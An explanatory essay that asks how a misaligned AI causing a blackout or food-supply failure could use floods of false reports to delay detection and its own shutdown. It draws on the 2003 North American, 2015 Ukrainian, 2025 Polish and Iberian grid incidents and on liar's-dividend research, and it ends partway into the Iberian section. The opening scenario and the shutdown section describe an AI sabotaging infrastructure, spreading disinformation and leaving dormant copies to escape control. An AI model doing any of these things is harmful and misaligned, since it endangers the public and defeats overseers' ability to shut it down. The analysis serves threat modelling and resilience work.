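# What an AI gains from days of confused recognition of an infrastructure failure

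## What it means to recognize an infrastructure failure late

When a power grid or a food supply fails, people have to recognize the failure before they can respond. Engineers, relief workers and residents find out at different times and from different evidence, and even an accident can leave many of them confused for a while. An AI that caused such a failure might try to prolong the confusion.

Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, cuts off a large region's electricity or disrupts the ordering and transport that keep its shops stocked. At the same time, it floods social networks, messaging groups and emergency lines with fabricated reports. Some describe outages in towns that still have power, some announce that power is back in towns that have none, and others offer invented causes or doctored notices from the grid company. People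 without power are sending genuine reports too, but readers elsewhere have trouble picking them out. False or irrelevant reports that compete with genuine ones are *noise*, whether they are fabrications or honest mistakes. The confusion might last hours or days, and what the AI gains from it depends on who is confused and about what.

### Detection, diagnosis and attribution

Recognizing a failure means learning three things, which people may learn at very different times. *Detection* is when someone able to act learns that a service has failed. *Diagnosis* is when engineers learn the technical cause. *Attribution* is when investigators identify the person, group or AI system responsible. A grid company can detect a blackout in seconds and still be arguing about its cause weeks later.

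Grid operators need to detect the failure and diagnose it at least roughly, because they have to know which lines and power stations they can safely switch back on. They do not need to know who is to blame. Relief agencies need to detect the failure and know which districts have lost power or food, how many people live there, and which hospitals are running on generators. They can send water and fuel without knowing why the supply stopped. A household in the affected area detects a power cut when the lights go out, however many false posts circulate, but noise can still distort its idea of how far the outage extends, how long it will last, and whether the shops will have food tomorrow.

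Unlike all of them, the AI developer's staff may hear about the blackout on the news and have no reason to connect it with their own system. Before they stop anything, they need to establish that their system caused it, or at least suspect this strongly enough to act.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the process slightly differently, into detection, verification, response and recovery, an order close to the standard procedure for computer security incidents. A flood of false reports would seem to do the most damage during verification, when responders confirm that the alarm is real. However, Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and concentrates on what to do afterwards.

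### The liar's dividend

Fabricated reports can do harm even when nobody believes them. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage liars gain when people know that convincing fakes exist, because they can more easily escape responsibility for things that really happened. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains that as people learn how realistic fakes have become, false claims that a genuine recording is artificial become more persuasive, so public education about fakes also helps liars. In a blackout, the equivalent would be a wave of posts dismissing real videos of dark streets as AI-generated.

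*Deep Fakes* also describes a case in which the damage stayed limited. In 2018 somebody altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that the shooting target she was tearing up looked like the US Constitution. Many people believed it, but the genuine picture was already circulating widely and available at its source, so checking was quick, and journalists were paying close attention. The fake was also poor, which nobody can count on now.

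Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no reply from the politician, and others saw one written by the researchers that falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

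The table gives the change in that index, in standard deviations, compared with no reply. The pooled column combines all four experiments.

| False reply | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Text, pooled | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.17 | not significant | not significant |
| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.21 | not significant | +0.14 |

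The dividend appeared when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had watched it on video. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the story and saw no reply opposed the politician, against 32 to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. The dividend appeared for video only once, just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling was running high, or that more participants had heard of deepfakes by then, but they could not confirm either explanation. They also note that the politician's reply to video was worded differently. It alleged a deepfake, which implies that somebody made an effort to create one.

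Only the last experiment asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments asked vaguer questions and found no significant fall. The researchers also compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People's awareness of fakes may add little to what liars could always gain by denying things. Or it may have made plain denials work better too, which the experiment could not test.

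The finding on video may not hold up either. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment and concludes that politicians may succeed in discrediting genuine recordings too.

None of these participants was judging a power cut. A politician's loyal supporters want a reason to stay loyal, and that motive is absent when a substation fails. The participants also had nothing to check the story against, whereas residents of a blacked-out city can check whether their lights work. The experiments better match the situation of people far away, such as a national official or an AI developer in another country, who may know of the outage only from what others write and film.

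Some writers nevertheless expect the dividend to matter in emergencies. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes the tsunami alerts around the Pacific on July 29, 2025. AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes, and Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been canceled. Beaty also notes that engagement with a viral post can fall by half in under two hours, before most fact-checkers have finished. He argues that people who know about such fakes may hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. That is plausible, but his evidence is about how fakes spread, and he doesn't measure whether anyone hesitates.

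### False outage reports in the Chinese floods of 2026

In early July 2026, during the floods that followed Typhoon Maysak, a message spread through chat groups in Qinzhou, in southern China's Guangxi region, saying that the entire city would lose power at 17:00 on July 6. The message frightened residents, and some began hoarding goods, according to 凤凰网's *防汛救灾期间编造钦州全域停电谣言，一男子被拘留* (2026), a news item based on police information. The local power supplier denied the claim, and police detained the message's author for seven days. 卢 (2026), in *广西钦州7月6日17点全市停电？*, called the claim false on July 6.

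According to a similar rumor in Guigang, also in Guangxi, the flood crest would cut power to the whole city at 23:00 on July 7. The power company denied it at about 21:00. 大河网's *鳄鱼出逃、全城停电？* (2026) lists it among eight flood rumors, including others about escaped crocodiles and a reservoir about to open its gates. The reservoir's managers responded that the water stood at 94.82 meters at 9:00 on July 7, 2.18 meters below the flood-season level.

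Chinese police later published 25 cases of flood and disaster rumors, for which they had punished 27 people. Several had used AI to make flood videos, but 聯合新聞網's *「用AI生成假淹水畫面」 陸公布25起汛災謠言案、27人遭罰* mentions no AI in the Qinzhou case, where one man's invented message set off panic buying. People usually spread rumors for attention and sometimes for money, as Digital Trends notes of the wider wave of fakes. Another 15 police cases included a man in Shenzhen who used AI to alter official typhoon notices. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* says his posts affected relief operations but does not describe how. Most of this information comes from police and state media, who have reasons to present rumors as harmful and their own response as quick.

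Guangxi had real outages during the same days. 温州网's *网传“广西横州抗蛇毒血清告急”不实* (2026) carries a notice from the regional grid company explaining that crews go in as the water recedes, survey the damage, bring generators to shelters and clinics, and then repair lines or reroute supply around those they cannot yet fix. The company does not attribute any of the delay in restoring power to rumors.

The Qinzhou and Guigang messages falsely announced blackouts, whereas the AI in the scenario would want to obscure a real one. The power companies could deny the messages before the blackouts were supposed to start because they did not depend on chat groups to know the state of their own networks.

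### Signals that do not pass through public reports

The fastest sign of trouble on a large grid is its frequency, the rate at which the alternating current reverses and returns: 50 cycles per second (hertz) in Europe and China, 60 in North America. Frequency holds steady only while power stations produce as much as customers consume. If a station drops out, the remaining generators slow down, and frequency begins to fall at a rate of roughly

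df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, S the combined capacity of the running generators and H their inertia, expressed as the number of seconds for which their stored motion could supply full output. For a 50-hertz grid with 50 gigawatts of generators and an H of five seconds, the loss of one gigawatt gives a fall of 0.1 hertz per second. Instruments register that almost at once. If a large city drops off the grid instead, consumption falls and frequency rises. Anyone with a suitable sensor in a wall socket can take the reading, anywhere on the same interconnected grid, so that outsiders can check a grid company's account. But frequency gives no location by itself, and a fault that darkens a few streets barely moves it.

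Control rooms have more detailed *telemetry*, the measurements that equipment sends in automatically. Substations typically transmit voltages, power flows and switch positions every few seconds, and newer instruments take dozens of readings per second. Operators can therefore often see where a failure began, which helps them start diagnosing it. This depends on working communication links and on software that displays the readings correctly.

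Smart meters help the utility locate outages below the substations. Many models store enough energy to send one last message when the supply fails, and it usually reaches the utility within seconds or a few minutes. In a very large outage, many of these messages get lost because the equipment that relays them has also lost power or too many arrive at once. The utility can then query the meters and treat a missing reply as a hint that the power is out, though a broken radio link also prevents a reply.

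Night-time satellite images are much slower. The American weather satellites most used for this pass over a given place at around 1:30 a.m. local time, and processed images follow some hours later. A blackout that starts at noon may not be visible in these images for half a day or more, and one that starts just after the pass has to wait for the following night. Clouds can hide it completely. Even so, a late picture of which towns are dark may be useful to a relief agency that distrusts both the rumors and the local authorities.

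Food has no equivalent of grid frequency. A supermarket chain can spot a break in its own supply within the day, because its tills record every sale and it knows when each truck is due. But warehouse stock can hide a failure at a port or processing plant for days or longer. Panic buying also empties shelves. The Qinzhou rumor would presumably have raised sales while deliveries arrived as usual, whereas a real break in supply shows up first in deliveries. An official needs both sales and delivery records to tell the two apart, and private companies own those records.

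Flooding social networks does not change any of these measurements. To change them, an AI would have to tamper with the instruments or the software behind them, which is a separate task and a harder one when there are several independent sources. The measurements can establish that a service has failed, and sometimes why, but not who caused the failure. To identify who did, investigators need computer logs, access records and the cooperation of the companies that hold them.

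### Repair, relief and shutdown

Confusion could postpone the repair of the failed service, relief for the people who depend on it, or the *shutdown* of the AI, which means halting its processes, cutting its access or switching off its hardware. The relevant measure for each is the *added delay*, the extra time before work begins that is due to confusion alone. If a crew waits two days for floodwater to recede, those days don't count as added delay.

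Operators can start repairs using their own telemetry. Relief workers depend more on reports from the public, since a meter can show that a house has lost power but not that someone inside has run out of insulin. Shutting down the AI responsible requires first tracing the failure to it, which may depend much more on technical evidence than on public reports.

A delay in shutdown would matter most if the AI could use the time to make control hard or impossible to regain. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running with nobody in control of it and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". By that definition, even a terrible blackout is not yet a loss of control if the developer can end the AI's part in it with a single command. Hours of confusion could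 matter a lot if, during that time, regaining control went from easy to "extremely costly", or from "extremely costly" to "impossible".

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the trading halts on a stock exchange. These can trip before anyone knows what caused the problem. Against a hostile AI, he recommends escalating measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks, computing centers or even power supplies, which someone must authorize. An official who doubts the evidence may hesitate to order a shutdown that would itself do great damage.

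Gruetzemacher thinks the most extreme incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones, but that some could unfold faster than people can decide. Stopping the AI may also take more than one step. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on other machines, ready to restart once the restrictions are lifted, so responders would have to find those copies first. But Gruetzemacher also counts electricity among the things the AI needs to survive, so a system that blacks out a region may shut down the data centers it runs on.

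## How grid operators missed the start of the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began with a few overgrown trees in Ohio cut power to an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It was an accident, and nobody spread false reports to hide it, but the operators in charge still missed its first stages for about 40 minutes, even though people at power stations and neighboring companies kept calling them. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up the day after the blackout.

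The blackout started on FirstEnergy's lines. FirstEnergy supplied Cleveland and Akron, and its neighbor American Electric Power (AEP) owned the other half of one of those lines. Separate regional coordinators oversaw the two utilities, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP.

### The alarms fail silently

A grid control room receives far more measurements than anyone can read, so operators rely on software that sounds an alarm when a reading is outside safe limits. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no system to warn operators that the alarms had stopped, so they noticed at most that no alarms were coming in. The main server failed at 14:41. The alarm program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and that server failed at 14:54. Computer staff received automatic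 pages, restarted the main server and by 15:08 believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the operators about them.

FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms, but the rest of the system kept collecting mostly accurate telemetry and passing it to AEP and MISO. If the operators had known the alarms were out, they could have checked the readings screen by screen, though slowly and with some difficulty. There were other signs of trouble. For a while the screens may have taken up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of one to three, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. The task force found no evidence that any operator noticed the charts.

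MISO should have been the backup. But soon after noon, its software for estimating the state of the grid gave a bad result. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, fixed the fault, forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. Wrong information about a line in southern Ohio then kept the program from working properly until 16:04.

### How one failed line overloads the next

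The heat that current produces in a power line grows with the square of the current, so 20% more current produces 44% more heat. As the line heats up, the metal expands and the line sags. If it sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and into the ground, and automatic switches disconnect the line, or *trip* it. The power shifts instantly to the remaining lines, so customers may notice nothing, but those lines now carry more current, so they heat up and sag too.

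FirstEnergy's first three major lines tripped because trees had grown into space that should have been clear. The lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings at the time, but each loss increased the load on the others. When the second line failed, the load on the third jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, which would roughly double the heating. Once all three had failed, their power shifted to smaller lines and overloaded them, and 16 of those eventually failed.

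Just before the first line tripped, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 lines, generators and other components. The trip removed that safety margin. Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore it, but the second line failed after 26 minutes.

| Time | What failed | What FirstEnergy's operators heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software | No warning |
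| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line, which reconnects automatically | AEP asks about it at 14:32; the operators have seen nothing |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line | No alarm; AEP calls at 15:19, still about the 14:27 trip |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line | From 15:35, calls from two power stations, another FirstEnergy control center and MISO |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line, this time for good | At 15:42 an operator tells computer staff that nothing is updating; around 15:45 the shift supervisor warns his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
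| By 15:59 | Twelve smaller lines | Operators send staff to substations; PJM warns at 15:56 that the Sammis–Star line is overloaded |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line | The cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have stopped | The blackout has spread across the Northeast |

### The telephone calls

When AEP first called, FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing at their end of the line. They discussed the call with some concern at 14:51, but found no evidence in their own control room and did not pursue it. At 15:19 AEP called again, and one of its technicians confirmed from the substation that the line had tripped. FirstEnergy repeated that it had received no alarm. A minute later AEP, also misled by the missing alarm, dismissed the correct reading from its own equipment as a "fluke".

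After 15:32 the calls came faster. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, and at 15:42 he said of his generator, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's operators began to accept that something was wrong, but they blamed local distribution wires or another company's grid. As late as 15:56, one of them thought AEP must have lost something major.

One caller added to the confusion by mistake. A crew trimming trees near the Hanna–Juniper line saw it touch a tree, but their report reached the control room under the name of a different line, and the operators could see that line was still carrying power.

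The operators also rarely told each other what they had heard. They worked on both sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and had no set procedure for briefing the next shift. One log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not establish whether its author wrote it then or later. According to *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, an article in the engineering trade magazine ENR, people in the control room did not understand the problem until 15:41, when the lights flickered.

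Because the alarms had failed, these calls were the best warning FirstEnergy had left. The Register (2004) reported that the operators trusted their systems and "even discounted phone calls". They did so without anyone fabricating evidence. Each caller described only one piece of the problem, and the absence of alarms seemed to contradict them all.

An AI trying to cause the same delay would have gained more from silencing the alarms than from flooding social media. The most useful callers were engineers at power stations and neighboring companies, and false posts would not have stopped them. False calls to the control room might have made real ones easier to dismiss, and in Ukraine in 2015 attackers used false calls to block customers' reports. In Ohio, though, false or irrelevant reports added little or nothing to the delay.

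### What an earlier cut could have prevented

FirstEnergy could still have tried *load shedding*, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. To estimate how much would have been enough, the task force first simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the simulations indicated that a cut that early would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

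Later, FirstEnergy would have needed to cut 1,500 megawatts of load, about an eighth of its total that afternoon. In the model, this raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal, above the 95% minimum suitable for the area. It also reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its rating to 101%.

The task force's modelers concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but elsewhere the task force warns that by 15:46 even a large cut may have come too late. The earlier time is probably more realistic, because FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect only a few customers by remote control. To disconnect most customers, someone would have had to drive out and operate the switches.

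Either way, the cut would have been small compared with what followed. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much.

But earlier detection might not have been enough. Even after 15:45, FirstEnergy never declared an emergency, and its operators had no simulator training for one. AEP and PJM recognized an overload and tried to relieve it by rearranging electricity sales between companies, but that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect and would barely have helped here. An operator who cuts power to part of a city also has trouble proving afterwards that something worse was coming. The task force recommended protecting operators who cut power under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation.

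### Seven minutes of cascade

The Sammis–Star line tripped without touching anything. The protective device on such a line, called a relay, divides the voltage by the current:

Z = V / I

In a short circuit, voltage falls and current rises, so their ratio, Z, becomes very small and the relay disconnects the line. A badly overloaded line in an area of low voltage can also lower Z enough to trip the relay. The Sammis–Star relay worked as designed, but there was no short circuit. Many of the lines that failed over the next few minutes tripped in the same way, which made the cascade spread faster and farther.

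Losing Sammis–Star closed the main route for power from southeastern Ohio to the north of the state. For about three minutes the grid settled after each new loss. Then the lines through western Ohio and Michigan failed, and a huge surge of power took a longer route through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario to reach customers in Michigan and northern Ohio. Relays cut those connections too. By 16:10:46 most of the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation to meet its demand. Frequency and voltage swung wildly, and power stations disconnected to protect their equipment.

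No operator could have analyzed all this and acted in time, and the only responses that helped were automatic. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power because they had separated from the unstable area, and automatic load shedding helped balance what remained. The US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, called the blackout "largely preventable" in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, but said nothing could have stopped it once it grew beyond a certain size.

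### Restoring power, finding the cause and assigning blame

Once the lights went out, the failure was easy to detect. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) said that parts of the United States waited two days for power, but the final report gives four. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

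Part of the delay in Ontario came from its nuclear reactors. Eleven were running at high power when the grid collapsed. Four reduced power and reconnected that evening, between 19:14 and 22:00. The other seven shut down and returned between August 17 and 25. A reactor that has shut down completely needs about two days before it can produce electricity again, and longer if it needs repairs. The nuclear stations had trouble getting timely news of the grid's recovery, but the investigators considered their restart times reasonable and found no need for changes.

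FirstEnergy restored its alarms before anyone knew why the software had stalled. On the night of the blackout, the company and the supplier of its control system concluded that a complete restart was the only available way to bring the alarms back, and the restart succeeded early the next morning. On November 19, three months after the blackout, the task force published its first findings on the causes.

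A false claim of responsibility came quickly by comparison. On August 18 the newspaper Al-Hayat published excerpts from a statement, supposedly from al-Qaeda, claiming that its fighters had hit two power plants. On September 4 an FBI official told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking", and the task force found no evidence of sabotage. Power was already returning to the last American areas without it when the statement appeared, and the task force records no repairs delayed by the claim.

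### Changes to monitoring and rules

In February 2004 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes. FirstEnergy also had to fix its alarm software, check every ten minutes whether the grid could survive another failure, and keep customers' calls from distracting its control-room staff. NERC ordered MISO to give its operators a real-time view of its lines and generators, and required at least five days of emergency training a year for operators across North America. The task force added that computer staff should get operators' consent before doing anything that changes how well monitoring tools work.

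NERC's rules were voluntary in 2003, and the most important of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make them binding. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. NERC later adopted TOP-010, a standard that requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them if their alarm software fails.

Operators can now also see more of what happens outside their own territory. After the blackout, ENR described pilot projects to monitor grid stability over wide areas in real time. Utilities have since installed well over a thousand high-speed instruments that precisely time-stamp their readings, so engineers can compare distant parts of the grid at the same instant.

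## How false calls blocked outage reports in Ukraine in 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Around the same time, thousands of false calls flooded at least one company's call center, so customers could not get through to report outages. This is the closest historical match to an AI hiding real outage reports among false ones, though the attackers were human and used phone calls instead of posts. The companies restored power within about six hours, and nobody has shown that the calls made anyone wait longer.

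The three companies were Prykarpattyaoblenergo in the western region of Ivano-Frankivsk, Kyivoblenergo in the area around the capital, and Chernivtsioblenergo in the southwest. They ran distribution networks, which carry electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses.

Much of what is known about the attack comes from a US government team that interviewed staff in Ukraine but could not independently review the technical evidence. The public version of its findings, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, does not mention the false calls. A restricted update of March 7, 2016, since released, does mention them: *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for attacks on industrial equipment. Eleven days later, SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity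 industry's center for sharing warnings, published *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

### From the first disconnection to restoration

The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations, which served 80,000 customers, and ICS-CERT counted more than 50 lost substations across all three.

Operators detected the failure immediately because their screens still worked. Their keyboards and mice had stopped responding, but they could see the cursor moving as the attackers switched off one substation after another. In Ohio in 2003, by contrast, the alarms had failed and the operators did not know it.

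| Time on December 23 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:30 to 15:35 | The first customers lose power |
| By about 16:00 | The attackers have struck all three companies |
| 16:30 | The intrusion at Kyivoblenergo ends |
| 18:00 | One control center loses its backup power, and its operators can no longer see the network |
| 18:56 | Kyivoblenergo has restored all its customers |
| By about 21:30 | The other companies have restored theirs |

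The last time is approximate, based on SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, which puts restoration at three to six hours.

The companies also knew roughly what was wrong almost at once. Prykarpattyaoblenergo announced at the time that "unauthorised persons" had interfered with its remote access system, according to the news report *IT experts say Ukraine blackout caused by a cyberattack* (2016). The crews did not need the details, which took investigators months to establish.

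### Restoring power by hand

A substation lowers the voltage of the electricity it receives and sends it on through circuit breakers, large switches that a control room can open or close remotely. When a breaker opens, everyone supplied through it loses power, but the breaker may be undamaged. The attackers opened the breakers and then disabled equipment the companies would have used to close them remotely.

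The companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. At Kyivoblenergo, each substation served about 2,700 customers on average, so one visit could restore power to thousands of homes even if nobody in them had called. The operators had seen which substations went off, and crews could check the breakers' positions on arrival.

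Customers' calls are more useful for smaller faults. If a wire falls in one street or a fuse blows at a local transformer, the control room may have no instrument there, so a call may be the first sign of trouble. On December 23 the main problem was much higher up in the network.

Prykarpattyaoblenergo asked its customers not to call so that its staff could deal with the crisis (Sobczak and Behr 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). This suggests that the company did not depend on calls to find the outage. But false calls had already swamped its lines, so it had little to lose by asking.

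The crews restored power quickly partly because they were used to running the network by hand. ICS-CERT found that none of the companies had planned for an attacker using their own controls against them. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The same attack could cause them a much longer outage, with or without false calls.

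### What the false calls achieved

SANS and E-ISAC first thought the attackers wanted to stop customers from telling operators how far the outage extended. After reviewing all the evidence, they considered it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, who could not reach the company or find out what was going on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* still gives the first explanation. The second explanation better fits what the operators could see on their screens, but the attackers may have misjudged how much the operators relied on calls.

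In the most direct account of the calls' effect, ICS-CERT reports that at one company they hindered customers from reporting outages and staff from coordinating their response. Poor coordination could have slowed repairs, for instance if a crew at a substation could not reach the control room. ICS-CERT lists the calls among the methods used "to disrupt operations and restoration", but it does not estimate how much delay they caused. The attackers also caused telephone problems in one case by disabling an internal telephone server, which cut off the company's contact with its regional offices and substations.

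SANS and E-ISAC blame the slower restoration on damaged equipment and on operators no longer being able to monitor the network. They treat the false calls as a supporting attack, separate from the destruction that made the outage worse.

The false calls delayed the return of power by a few hours at the very most, and may not have delayed it at all. Kyivoblenergo restored its last customers three hours and 21 minutes after the first disconnections, and less than two and a half hours after the intrusion ended. Its staff must have spent much of that time driving to 30 substations and switching them on, so the calls could have caused little of the delay. Even in the places that waited longest, the outage lasted about six hours.

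To measure the effect of the false calls, investigators would need to know when each crew set out and how long it waited for instructions. They could also compare a company that received the calls with one that did not, but it isn't clear which companies received them. Sobczak and Behr name Prykarpattyaoblenergo as the target. ICS-CERT mentions one company without naming it, while SANS reproduces a notice in which Kyivoblenergo reported technical failures on its own call line. None of these accounts states when the false calls started or stopped, or how many genuine callers failed to get through.

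Blocked phone lines may have left some households without power longer than their neighbors. If a local fuse had blown, the homes it served would have stayed dark after the substation came back on. Residents would have needed to report the outage, and a blocked line could have left them without power for the rest of the evening. The published accounts do not describe such a case.

The evidence for confusion and anger among customers is also indirect. SANS and E-ISAC inferred that customers would be frustrated because they couldn't get help or information, but did not survey any. The weather that day was mild, with temperatures reaching the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10°C) in much of the country, whereas Kyiv's December average is 28°F (−2°C). Hospitals and important government buildings had generators, and many residents were used to power cuts. Few people would have needed urgent help, so the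 case offers little guidance on how blocked phone lines would affect people who did.

Both US analyses recommend that power companies prepare for floods of calls, for instance by arranging with telephone providers to filter them. ICS-CERT also advises companies to consider how they will record such calls for investigators.

### Impaired controls after the lights returned

The companies' control systems took far longer to recover than the power supply. On February 25, 2016, two months after the attack, CISA reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints. Even the manufacturer could not repair some of the damaged communication devices, so the companies had to replace them. Sobczak and Behr found that the companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

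A distribution network can keep supplying power without its control system because, as SANS explains, a live line carries current until something switches it off. But without that system, operators may have trouble seeing a new fault or responding to it remotely. Customers' calls were therefore probably more useful during those months than on the evening of the attack, when the operators had watched the substations go off. A flood of false calls in January might have delayed repairs more than the one in December did, even though it would have hidden a much smaller outage.

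### Attribution and the origin of the calls

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Reuters' *Ukraine Utility Cyber Attack Wider Than First Reported* (2016), published on January 5, dates the accusation to the previous week. Analysts at SANS were privately skeptical at first, because companies with unreliable equipment sometimes find unrelated malicious software and blame it for an ordinary failure. They later rated the attack as confirmed but did not name an attacker.

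*Ukraine sees Russian hand in cyber attacks on power grid* (Polityuk, 2016) reports that Ukraine's energy ministry announced the results of its own investigation on February 12. The ministry said the attackers had used an internet provider based in Russia and made phone calls from inside Russia, but it did not directly accuse the Russian government. The false calls thus gave investigators another lead. An AI that floods emergency lines or social networks might also leave records with telephone companies and platforms, which could help people trace it.

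The United States took much longer to assign blame publicly. In 2020, its prosecutors indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over attacks on Ukraine's grid, according to a later WHDH report. On July 20, 2021, more than five and a half years after the blackout, CISA updated its alert to attribute the attack to Russian state attackers. An AI that stayed unidentified for that long would gain a lot of time, but the false calls do not explain the delay. Sobczak and Behr describe senior US officials who kept quiet in 2016 even though many experts already suspected Russia.

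### Poland in December 2025

The Ukrainian operators could see their substations but could not control them. On December 29, 2025, an attack in Poland left operators unable to see or control more than 30 wind and solar farms, though the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of the country's national computer security teams, explains that the attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, so the distribution companies could no longer communicate with these sites or operate them remotely.

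Such substations normally have no staff, so when their telemetry stops, somebody has to go there or find another source of information. A false report could do more harm here than it did in Ukraine, because if people called to say that several farms had stopped producing, the operator could not check this on its usual screens. The loss would show up in the grid's frequency only if it were large enough.

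In this case the uncertainty did not endanger the wider grid. CERT Polska reports that the attackers' access created a risk of stopping production at the 30 sites, but that the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk went further, telling government leaders on January 14, 2026, that the system had never been at risk.

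The attackers also targeted a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but its security software blocked them and the heat stayed on. Keeping the heat on mattered more than it would have in Ukraine in 2015, because Poland was having snowstorms and low temperatures.

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The security company Dragos instead attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, the group it holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

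The attack was more confusing at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down at about 7:00. Contractors were doing maintenance there, and the staff wrongly assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The staff started recovery work at about 7:30, while the attacker was still active in the plant's network, where the attacker stayed until about 10:10. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

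The mistaken explanation could have delayed diagnosis much more than it delayed repair. The plant reported the shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew of similar events that day. Its analysis still took more than three months. The repair made the analysis harder. To restart the plant quickly, the operators reset its controllers and reloaded them from backups, which shortened the outage but erased records the investigators could have used.

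## Rumor and repair in the Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about half a minute. About 55 million people lost power, including a few in France, and Bialek (2026) calls it the largest blackout in Europe since the Italian one of 2003. Engineers began restarting the grid within minutes, before anyone knew why it had failed, and by seven the next morning almost everyone in Spain had electricity again. Invented explanations spread in the meantime. Spanish investigators later found that problems with power stations, remote controls and telephone links had slowed the restart.

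### Too much voltage

The Iberian grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid. The 2003 cascade in North America, by contrast, spread through overloaded lines.

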